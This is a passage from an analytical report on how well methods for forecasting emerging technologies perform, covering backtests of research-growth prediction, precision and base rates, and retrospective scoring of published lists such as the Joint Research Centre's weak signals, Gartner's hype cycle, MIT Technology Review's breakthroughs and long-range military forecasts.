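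| Civics (law, economics and politics) | 4,473 | 3.5% | 20% | 30% |

Six of the nine fields met the benchmark, though basic physics did so with only 5 hits from 14 forecasts. Across all nine fields, about 530 of the method's roughly 1,500 forecasts were right. This precision of 35% is about nine times the base rate of 3.8%, which is strong evidence that research growth is partly predictable three years ahead.

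Part of this success comes from the definition of growth. A community at its peak in the forecast year must raise its share by 26% in three years to count as growing exceptionally. One that peaked six years earlier must reach twice its old peak, because the required growth of 8% a year compounds over nine years. Of the 5,397 communities at their peak in 2013, 967 went on to grow exceptionally, compared with 4 of the 13,150 that had peaked more than five years before.

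An analyst could ignore the formula and flag every community at its peak. In 2013 this rule would have had a precision of 18%, a recall of 82% and a critical success index of 17%. The full formula roughly doubles the rule's precision but misses more of the communities that grow. Its critical success index was about 27% in 2014.

Two details of the test also slightly favoured the method. The team chose the weights using forecasts from 2013 and 2014, then reported accuracy for 2014. This probably matters little, since the formula has only four weights, fitted to more than 160,000 cases. The team also set the number of forecasts at 1.5 times the number of communities that later grew exceptionally. Nobody would know that number in advance, though an analyst could have estimated it from earlier years.

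### Growing communities, large and small

Eight of the ten computing communities with the highest scores in 2014 grew exceptionally. The ten included software-defined networks, malware on mobile phones, wireless charging for electric vehicles and the Internet of Things. An engineer in 2014 would have recognised most of the ten, which limits their value as early warning.

Another of the eight was "nature-inspired optimisation", a family of problem-solving methods modelled on natural systems such as ant colonies and bird flocks. Its share of papers grew by 18% a year. In 2015 the operations researcher Kenneth Sörensen complained that many of these supposedly new methods were old ones described with a new metaphor. The backtest counts this community as a success because it measures only the number of papers.

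Smaller communities were much harder to forecast. When Klavans and colleagues included those with fewer than 20 papers, the method missed the 25% benchmark in every year they tested. A community with five papers needs only seven in the target year to qualify, so small random changes decide whether it does. The team left out small communities partly for this reason and partly because none of its users had shown interest in them. However, people searching for weak signals want to find these small communities.

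Hindsight also affected the smallest communities most. At least 5% of all communities showed exceptional growth in years well before the team built its 2012 map, but the share dropped sharply for years near or after the map's completion. As in Small and colleagues' search, later papers had helped to form the older clusters, so the software may have separated out tiny new topics that it would have put into larger clusters if run at the time. Klavans and colleagues estimate that later citations would move fewer than 1% of papers a year between communities, but new topics contain so few papers that even this could change them a good deal.

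A second map, which the team built from data up to 2018, showed a similar problem. Of its ten highest-scoring computing communities for 2014, the five largest all grew exceptionally, but only one of the five smallest did. Two of the failures had no clear subject, and the team could label them only "general computing" and "general image processing".

The team also used the second map to make real forecasts for 2021. The top ten in artificial intelligence included generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks in which one learns to produce realistic images by trying to fool the other), image captioning and hate speech detection. CSET has used forecasts from this method to identify AI research areas likely to be especially active.

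Such forecasts are hard to check because communities split. In a later map of science, Murdick and Klavans found a 2018 community that worked on generative adversarial networks for editing images. By 2021 it had broken up into communities on video repair, biometric security, video compression and other subjects. Someone who counted only papers in the original community might conclude that the topic had declined, even if its successors together had grown rapidly.

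### From growth to citations

Murdick and Klavans report that later work met the FUSE benchmark in most fields. They attribute the largest gains to better maps of research communities, and smaller gains to better indicators. *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) provides 81 candidate indicators for 20,747 communities, all with 2016 as the forecast year. With so many candidates, some will fit that year well by chance, so the best of them need testing on a different year.

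Murdick and Klavans have since stopped forecasting exceptional growth and now predict how many citations a community's papers will receive on average. Their model explains 67% of the variation between communities in a 2018 map and 73% in a 2021 map. To check that it holds up over time, they applied the equations fitted to the 2021 map to the 2018 map, where the equations explained 60%.

This is encouraging, but the test applied new equations to old data, and a forecaster has to do the reverse. Murdick and Klavans did test old equations on new data for total citations, and the 2018 equations kept at least 97% of their explanatory power on the 2021 map. Total citations are easier to predict, though, because large communities tend to receive more of them. They say the model can separate areas of higher and lower impact but is not precise enough to forecast individual breakthroughs.

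### Looking for breakthroughs

A few researchers have tried to detect breakthroughs directly. In 2019 Jos Winnink, Robert Tijssen and Anthony van Raan ran five algorithms on papers published from 1990 to 1994, looking for unusual citation patterns in the first two to three years after publication. The algorithms flagged many papers, and a small share of these later counted as breakthroughs, for example because they led to a Nobel Prize. The researchers concluded that experts still had to decide which of the others were important.

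In 2021 James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT described DELPHI in *Nature Biotechnology*. It is a machine-learning system trained on the networks of authors, journals and citations around biotechnology papers. In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 important biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014.

That is a recall of 95%, but recall doesn't measure how many unimportant papers the system would have flagged. Weis and Jacobson defined high impact as the top 5% of papers by a measure of their position in the network. If biotechnologists publish 50,000 papers in a year, the top 5% is 2,500 papers, far more than a funder could study closely.

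*Identifying entrepreneurial discovery processes with weak and strong technology signals* compared signals in European patents from 2000 to 2009 with inventions from 2010 to 2018. Patents related to weak signals were more likely to be high-impact than patents related to strong ones. This partly supports looking for rare terms that are growing. But the comparison doesn't show how many weak signals failed to develop, which an analyst needs to know before acting on one.

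### Why rare successes produce long lists

Even an accurate method produces mostly false alarms when very few topics matter. Suppose a scan covers 10,000 topics, 50 of which will turn out to matter, and the method catches 90% of those 50 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 45 topics that matter and about 498 that don't, so only about one in 12 flagged topics matters.

Lowering the rate of false alarms helps far more than raising recall:

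| Share of unimportant topics flagged | Important topics found (of 50) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 10 | 82% |

If the method caught all 50 important topics and still flagged 5% of the rest, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%.

The results of Klavans and colleagues don't carry over to technologies that matter, partly because those are rarer than the exceptional growth they predicted. Their method caught about 53% of the research communities that grew exceptionally and wrongly flagged about 3.8% of the others. About one community in 27 grew exceptionally. If only one topic in 200 mattered and the same rates applied, a scan of 10,000 topics would flag about 400 and find 26 of the 50 that mattered. Precision, the share of flagged topics that were flagged correctly, would fall from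 35% to about 6%.

Even so, a ministry with the staff to read 540 summaries would see 45 of the 50 topics that matter.

### Testing only on known successes

Many demonstrations of scanning methods avoid this problem by starting with a technology already known to have succeeded. Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is a natural choice. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov reported isolating it in 2004 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2010. A team can search for "graphene", plot the number of papers and show that its indicator would have raised an alarm in 2006, for example.

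Almost any indicator that responds to growth would flag graphene, because papers on graphene did multiply. A team testing its indicator on graphene can also lower the threshold until it flags the topic impressively early, without having to check how many other topics would have crossed the same threshold in 2006 and then faded.

Choosing the search term also depends on hindsight. An analyst in 2004 had no particular reason to pick "graphene" out of thousands of materials. Klavans and colleagues describe how research communities already working on graphite could quickly take up the discovery, and how many of the researchers who moved to graphene came from fields such as carbon nanotubes. Some of the earliest papers may therefore have looked like continuations of older subjects.

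Tests on small sets of well-known technologies have the same weakness. Cauthen, Rai and colleagues trained a neural network on the yearly publication counts of 22 technologies to tell whether a technology was just emerging or already growing. On six other technologies, its accuracy ranged from 58.3% to 100%, averaging 84.6%. But all 28 were already recognised technologies, so the test doesn't show how the network would handle the thousands of topics that never became technologies.

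A test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, like the one used in the test on award-winning patents, also makes a method look more precise than it would be in a real scan. The method in the earlier example would have a precision of about 95% on such a set, compared with 8% in the scan of 10,000 topics.

Adding failures to the test set is therefore only a start. FUSE planned to include them and, according to Porter and colleagues, used cold fusion as an example. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Papers multiplied within months, but most laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed. A growth-based indicator would probably have flagged cold fusion in 1990. Requiring a term to appear in several different years wouldn't have excluded it for long, because a small group of believers kept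 publishing.

Most failed topics are not as famous as cold fusion, however. A fair test of whether a method could have spotted graphene would include every topic that was growing as fast as graphene in 2006. Hardly anyone remembers most of those topics, so the team would have to identify them by applying a fixed rule to an old copy of the database.

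## How have published lists of emerging technologies turned out?

Most backtests count a topic as a success if researchers keep writing about it. A ministry cares more about whether the technology went on sale, won regulatory approval and stayed in use. A few researchers have checked old lists for these outcomes and found success rates from about one in ten to three in four. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they scored success.

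### Rereading the Joint Research Centre's 2019 list

The 256 weak signals that Eulaerts and colleagues found in papers up to 2018 are now old enough to check, but the choice of examples can make the list look good or bad. One entry is semaglutide, then a new diabetes drug, which the 2019 report called promising for obesity because patients had lost weight on it. US regulators approved it for that use in 2021, and it became one of the world's best-selling medicines. Another is supersingular isogeny cryptography, a way to agree on secret keys that was meant to resist quantum computers. In 2022 two mathematicians at KU Leuven in Belgium broke the best-known version in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A third is the lung cancer drug rovalpituzumab tesirine. Its owner, AbbVie, abandoned it in August 2019, the month the Joint Research Centre finished running the software for the scan.

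Taking every entry in a category avoids picking favourites. The list has ten entries under "neural networks":

| Entry | First described | Position in 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long short-term memory networks | 1997 | In Google's translation service | Transformers replaced them in most language work |
| Hierarchical recurrent networks | 1990s | Research method | Transformers mostly replaced them |
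| Quaternion-valued networks | 1990s | Small research topic | Still a small research topic |
| 3D convolutional networks | 2010 | Common in research on video and medical scans | Still common for medical scans |
| Convolutional autoencoders | 2011 | Common research tool | Part of the image generator Stable Diffusion |
| Deep Q-learning | 2013 | Famous for learning Atari games | Textbook method with few products |
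| Generative adversarial networks | 2014 | Used to make fake photographs | Diffusion models overtook them for making images |
| Sharpening low-resolution images | 2014 | In Nvidia's graphics cards | Standard in video games |
| Dilated convolutional networks | 2015 | In Google Assistant's voice | Still in use, but less prominent |
| Residual networks | 2015 | Standard for recognising images | Their shortcut connections are in nearly every large network |

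Nearly all of these proved useful, and residual connections became part of almost everything that followed. But the newest of the ten was already three years old when the scan's data ended, and several were already in products used by millions of people. A machine-learning researcher would have learned almost nothing from this part of the list, though a minister might have learned something.

The eight entries under "vaccines and antiviral treatment" are easier to judge, because a regulator's approval has a date:

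| Entry | Position in 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Nonavalent HPV vaccine | Approved in 2014 | In wide use |
| Glecaprevir/pibrentasvir for hepatitis C | Approved in 2017 | Still a standard treatment |
| Shingles vaccine | Older vaccine from 2006, better one from 2017 | The newer one sells more than £3 billion a year |
| Ebola vaccine | Had worked in a large trial in Guinea | EU and US approval in November and December 2019 |
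| MK-8591 for HIV | In trials | US regulator halted trials in 2021; Merck later resumed at lower doses |
| Zika vaccine | In trials | No approved vaccine |
| Staphylococcal kayviruses, which kill bacteria | Experimental | Still experimental in Europe and the US |
| Viral outgrowth test for HIV | Standard laboratory test since the 1990s | Still a laboratory test |

Three of the eight technologies were already on sale. Eulaerts and colleagues themselves called the HIV test the "gold standard" for its purpose. The Ebola vaccine is the clearest success, with a lead time of a few months. The 2019 report also described an implant that would slowly release the drug MK-8591 into the body, but the regulator stopped the implant's trials, along with several others, after some participants' immune cell counts fell. Zika vaccines stalled because the epidemic faded, leaving too few infections for a trial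 to show that a vaccine worked.

These 18 entries are 7% of the list and come from only two categories, so they can't give an accuracy rate for the whole list. Neural networks spread as free software within months, while a battery can take decades to reach a factory. The tables do show how many entries were already established technologies when Eulaerts and colleagues listed them.

### Two absences

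The 256 entries include neither the transformer nor the mRNA vaccine, probably the two most important technologies of the following years in these two categories. Google researchers had published the transformer 18 months before the scan's data ended, and Google began using one in its search engine in October 2019.

One possible reason is that the neural network shares its name with the electrical transformer, which engineers have written about for more than a century. Suppose Scopus held 50,000 papers on electrical transformers from 1996 to 2018, 20% of them from the last three years, and 300 on the neural network, all from those three years. A search for "transformer" would find 50,300 papers, 10,300 of them recent, and the activeness would be about 20%, close to that of science as a whole. A search for "self-attention", the mechanism inside the network, would have done better, but an analyst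 would have needed to know that the term was important.

mRNA vaccines, which carry instructions that cells use to make a piece of a virus, had a different problem. Researchers had shown in 1990 that mRNA injected into mice makes their cells produce a protein, so by 2018 the subject had decades of older papers to hold its activeness down. The entry on Zika vaccines may have included some mRNA candidates, because the American company Moderna was testing one. News would have been a better source here. Moderna raised about $600 million on the stock market in December 2018, a record for a biotechnology company at the time. Regulators authorised its COVID-19 vaccine, and one from Pfizer and BioNTech, two years later.

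Nobody could expect a scan of papers to predict the pandemic that made mRNA vaccines famous. Two omissions are also easy to name in hindsight, and they are not enough to calculate the list's recall.

### Testing a health early-warning system like a diagnostic test

Health services have a practical reason to check their scans because they pay for the treatments that arrive. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) evaluated the predictions of Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre with the methods used for diagnostic tests, such as blood tests. The Centre had predicted which technologies would have a significant impact, and three to five years later experts judged which ones had.

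| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of high-impact technologies that the Centre predicted) | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity (share of the others that it correctly ruled out) | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value (share of its "no impact" predictions that were right) | 98% | 92–99% |

These percentages and their ranges fit a test of roughly 118 technologies, of which only seven had a high impact:

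| | High impact | Not high impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre predicted impact | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Centre did not | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 7 | 111 | 118 |

The 98% is only modestly better than the 94% that predicting "no impact" every time would have achieved. The 14% is better than chance, because 35 technologies chosen at random would have included about two of the seven, and the Centre found five. A random choice would include five or more only about one time in 40. The estimate of sensitivity rests on only seven technologies, and it would have been 57% instead of 71% if the Centre had missed one more.

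Simpson and colleagues considered the accuracy acceptable, and for a health service it probably is, because having the Centre's staff look into 30 technologies that came to little costs far less than an unplanned drug bill. The researchers describe their work as the first quantitative evaluation of such a system's predictions, and warn that expert opinion is an imperfect standard.

Murphy, Packer and colleagues (2007), in *Effective early warning systems for new and emerging health technologies*, asked the 13 members of EuroScan, an international network of early warning systems, to grade the characteristics of an effective system, and then compared existing systems with those characteristics. The comparison can show whether a system follows what its peers consider good practice, but not whether its predictions come true.

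### Gartner's hype cycle

The consulting firm Gartner has published its Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies every year since 1995. The chart places each technology on a curve that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs to a plateau of routine use. Each placement is therefore a prediction, which makes the charts easier to check than a plain list.

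The investor Michael Mullany wrote a retrospective of Gartner's hype cycles after failing to find one. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well." The opening, reproduced in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), revisits the 1995 chart. Object-oriented programming had become so common that nobody remarked on it, emergent computing had vanished, and speech recognition, which Gartner had shown as almost mature, took decades longer. A summary in *Worth Reading* (2020) lists Mullany's other conclusions, including that many technologies die and that some major ones went unnoticed even as they became mainstream.

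The Economist's *Free exchange* column extended Mullany's work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from innovation through excitement and disappointment to wide use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. If the four in ten that recover make up that fifth, about half of all technologies enter the trough. The rest either become widely used without a slump or disappear before reaching one.

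In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker acknowledges that some technologies enter the trough and never come out. But if two in five recover, a company should expect a technology in the trough to fail, even though the shape of the curve encourages it to wait for a recovery. The old charts alone can't always show how a technology turned out, because it can leave the chart when it succeeds, when it fails or when Gartner renames it.

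### The magazine lists

*MIT Technology Review* has named ten breakthrough technologies in most years since 2001, promising that they will soon have a profound impact on the economy and on how people live and work. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) tested this by looking up sales, mostly for 2015, of the 40 technologies on the first four lists (2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005). Seven had names too vague for any market report to cover, such as "enviromatics" and "untangling code".

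Only four of the 40 had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Funk therefore puts the success rate at 10% and calls the forecasts poor. The rate depends heavily on where the line goes:

| Minimum sales | Technologies that reached it (of 40) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 | 3% |
| $10 billion | 4 | 10% |
| $1 billion | 12 | 30% |
| $100 million | 19 | 48% |

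The age of a list also matters. Six of the ten technologies from 2001 had passed $1 billion in sales, but none of the ten from 2005 had. Funk replies that a forecast is of little use if readers have to wait more than 10 or 15 years for it to come true. That is reasonable for an investor, but less so for a research ministry. Natural language processing, from the 2001 list, had sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion when Funk checked, several years before ChatGPT. Regulators approved the first drug based on RNA interference, from the 2004 list, a year after he published.

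Funk's more damaging finding was that the magazine's lists missed eight technologies that took off after 2003 and had sales above $10 billion. They included smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion), the Internet of Things ($130 billion) and tablet computers ($60 billion). He collected the eight from the business press and didn't try to find them all, so the magazine listed at most four of 12 such technologies.

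This result, like a word count, depends on which name is used for each technology. Funk searched for "big data" instead of "data mining" and "smart grid" instead of "power grid control" because market analysts use those terms, and both counted as successes. But he counted the Internet of Things as a miss, although wireless sensors are a large part of it and "wireless sensor networks" had been on the 2003 list. If he had treated those two as the same technology, the magazine would have had five successes and seven misses.

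Funk blames the misses on the people the editors consulted. University scientists expect new technology to come from new science, and entries such as "glycomics" and "metabolomics" sound like the names of academic departments. The missed technologies were products that became possible as chips, memory and internet connections got cheaper. His explanation fits the data, though he leaves a proper test to later research. The same problem would affect software that scans scientific papers, since some new products, such as tablet computers, didn't depend on a new scientific result.

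In a later essay, *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Issues in Science and Technology), Funk accuses *Technology Review* and *Scientific American* of forecasting much the same technologies each year under different names. He doesn't score the lists there, but he cites one forecast with a figure and a date. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation predicted that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. By 2019 the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes was far below $5 billion and barely growing. The comparison is a little unfair, because those are only two kinds of nanotechnology. But graphene is often used to show that a scanning method works, and its sales were still very small 15 years after its discovery.

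Duarte and Zhang (2025), in *techno-optimism and the flop*, reviewed the magazine's lists up to 2024, about 240 technologies in all, and named some that had failed, including phones with 3D displays (2010), materials that instantly heal wounds (2007) and cars that communicate with one another (2015). They want the editors to explain past failures, but not to limit themselves to safe picks. The magazine has since printed an article on these failures, according to *Flipping Flops*, a notice from MIT DUSP, the department where Duarte teaches.

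### Experts looking 20 years ahead or more

Long-range forecasts by experts seem to do much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected predictions for 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, such as "a mortar round will be precision guided". Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields for accuracy from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

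The army scientists Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if, by 2020 and in at least one country, the technology had passed its tests as a complete system, was on sale, or was in military use, even experimentally. They contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year. Under this rule, a 1996 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2020 would succeed only if it arrived between about 2013 and 2027. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail under this rule but earn full marks from Kott and Perconti.

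Under a generous rule, a forecaster can also score well by including things that specialists already have, as with the approved vaccines on the Joint Research Centre's list. One of the 81 statements, from 1996, is that a cruise missile will be stealthy, but the US Air Force had begun to receive such missiles several years earlier. Some statements also contradict one another. One source predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have laser weapons, and two others predicted an aircraft laser that could destroy other aircraft. Counting both sides pulls the average towards one half, whatever happens. However, Kott and Perconti made the forecasts harder to satisfy by turning cautious statements, such as "it is possible, if research succeeds", into firm predictions.

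The differences between subjects are more informative than the average, because the same rule applied to all of them. Forecasts about sensing, computing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. In 2002, Richard Albright found a similar gap in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 predictions for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright argued that computing power was already rising and its cost falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Funk makes a similar argument for watching component prices. Anyone scanning for new technologies could add such prices to the counts of papers and patents, at least in fields where engineers have measured them for years.

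### What makes a list hard to score

Scorers have to discard many forecasts because they are vague or undated. Kott and Perconti excluded phrases such as "growing role of information", and left out a well-regarded 1992 study of future warfare because it gave no date for its predictions. The Joint Research Centre's entries also lack dates. "Zika virus vaccine" includes no claim about when, or whether, a regulator will approve one, so the lack of an approved vaccine after seven years could be a failure or a delay. For the same reason, Duarte and Zhang treat brain–machine interfaces, from the 2001 list, as possibly dormant.

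Even a specific entry can correctly identify a demand but not the technology that will meet it. In 2015 *Technology Review* chose Project Loon, Google's plan to provide internet access from balloons. Google closed it in 2021, while Starlink went on to provide internet access to remote places from satellites. Duarte and Zhang suggest that the editors should state the purpose each technology would serve, so that readers could score the purpose and the technology separately.

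The technologies that a list leaves out are even harder to recover. Gartner (2016) reduced more than 2,000 technologies to a short selection for its 2016 chart, and a reader who sees only the selection can't tell whether the rejected ones did any worse. An army suffers more from failing to foresee an enemy's weapon than from preparing for one that never arrives, but Kott and Perconti did not try to count the technologies that their forecasters had failed to predict. They consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

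A warning can also affect whether its prediction comes true. Simpson and colleagues point out that early-warning systems exist partly to control the spread of new treatments. If hospitals decided not to buy an expensive device because the Centre had warned them about it, the experts would later have recorded a low impact, and the Centre's prediction would have counted as a false alarm. If 5 of its roughly 30 false alarms came about this way, its real precision would be 10 out of 35, or 29%, twice the measured figure.

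Forecasts can also make themselves come true. By another of Kott and Perconti's measures, 89% of the statements were right because they pointed to areas where research had advanced and was still attracting investment. Armies decide much of that investment, and their planners read such forecasts. In Europe, *Weak signals in Science and Technologies 2019* (Joanny and colleagues, 2020) advised policymakers to create incentives for patenting in 136 of the Joint Research Centre's 256 signals. If governments followed that advice, patents on those topics would rise whether or not the technologies worked, and analysts running a later scan could take the rise as proof that the signals had been right.
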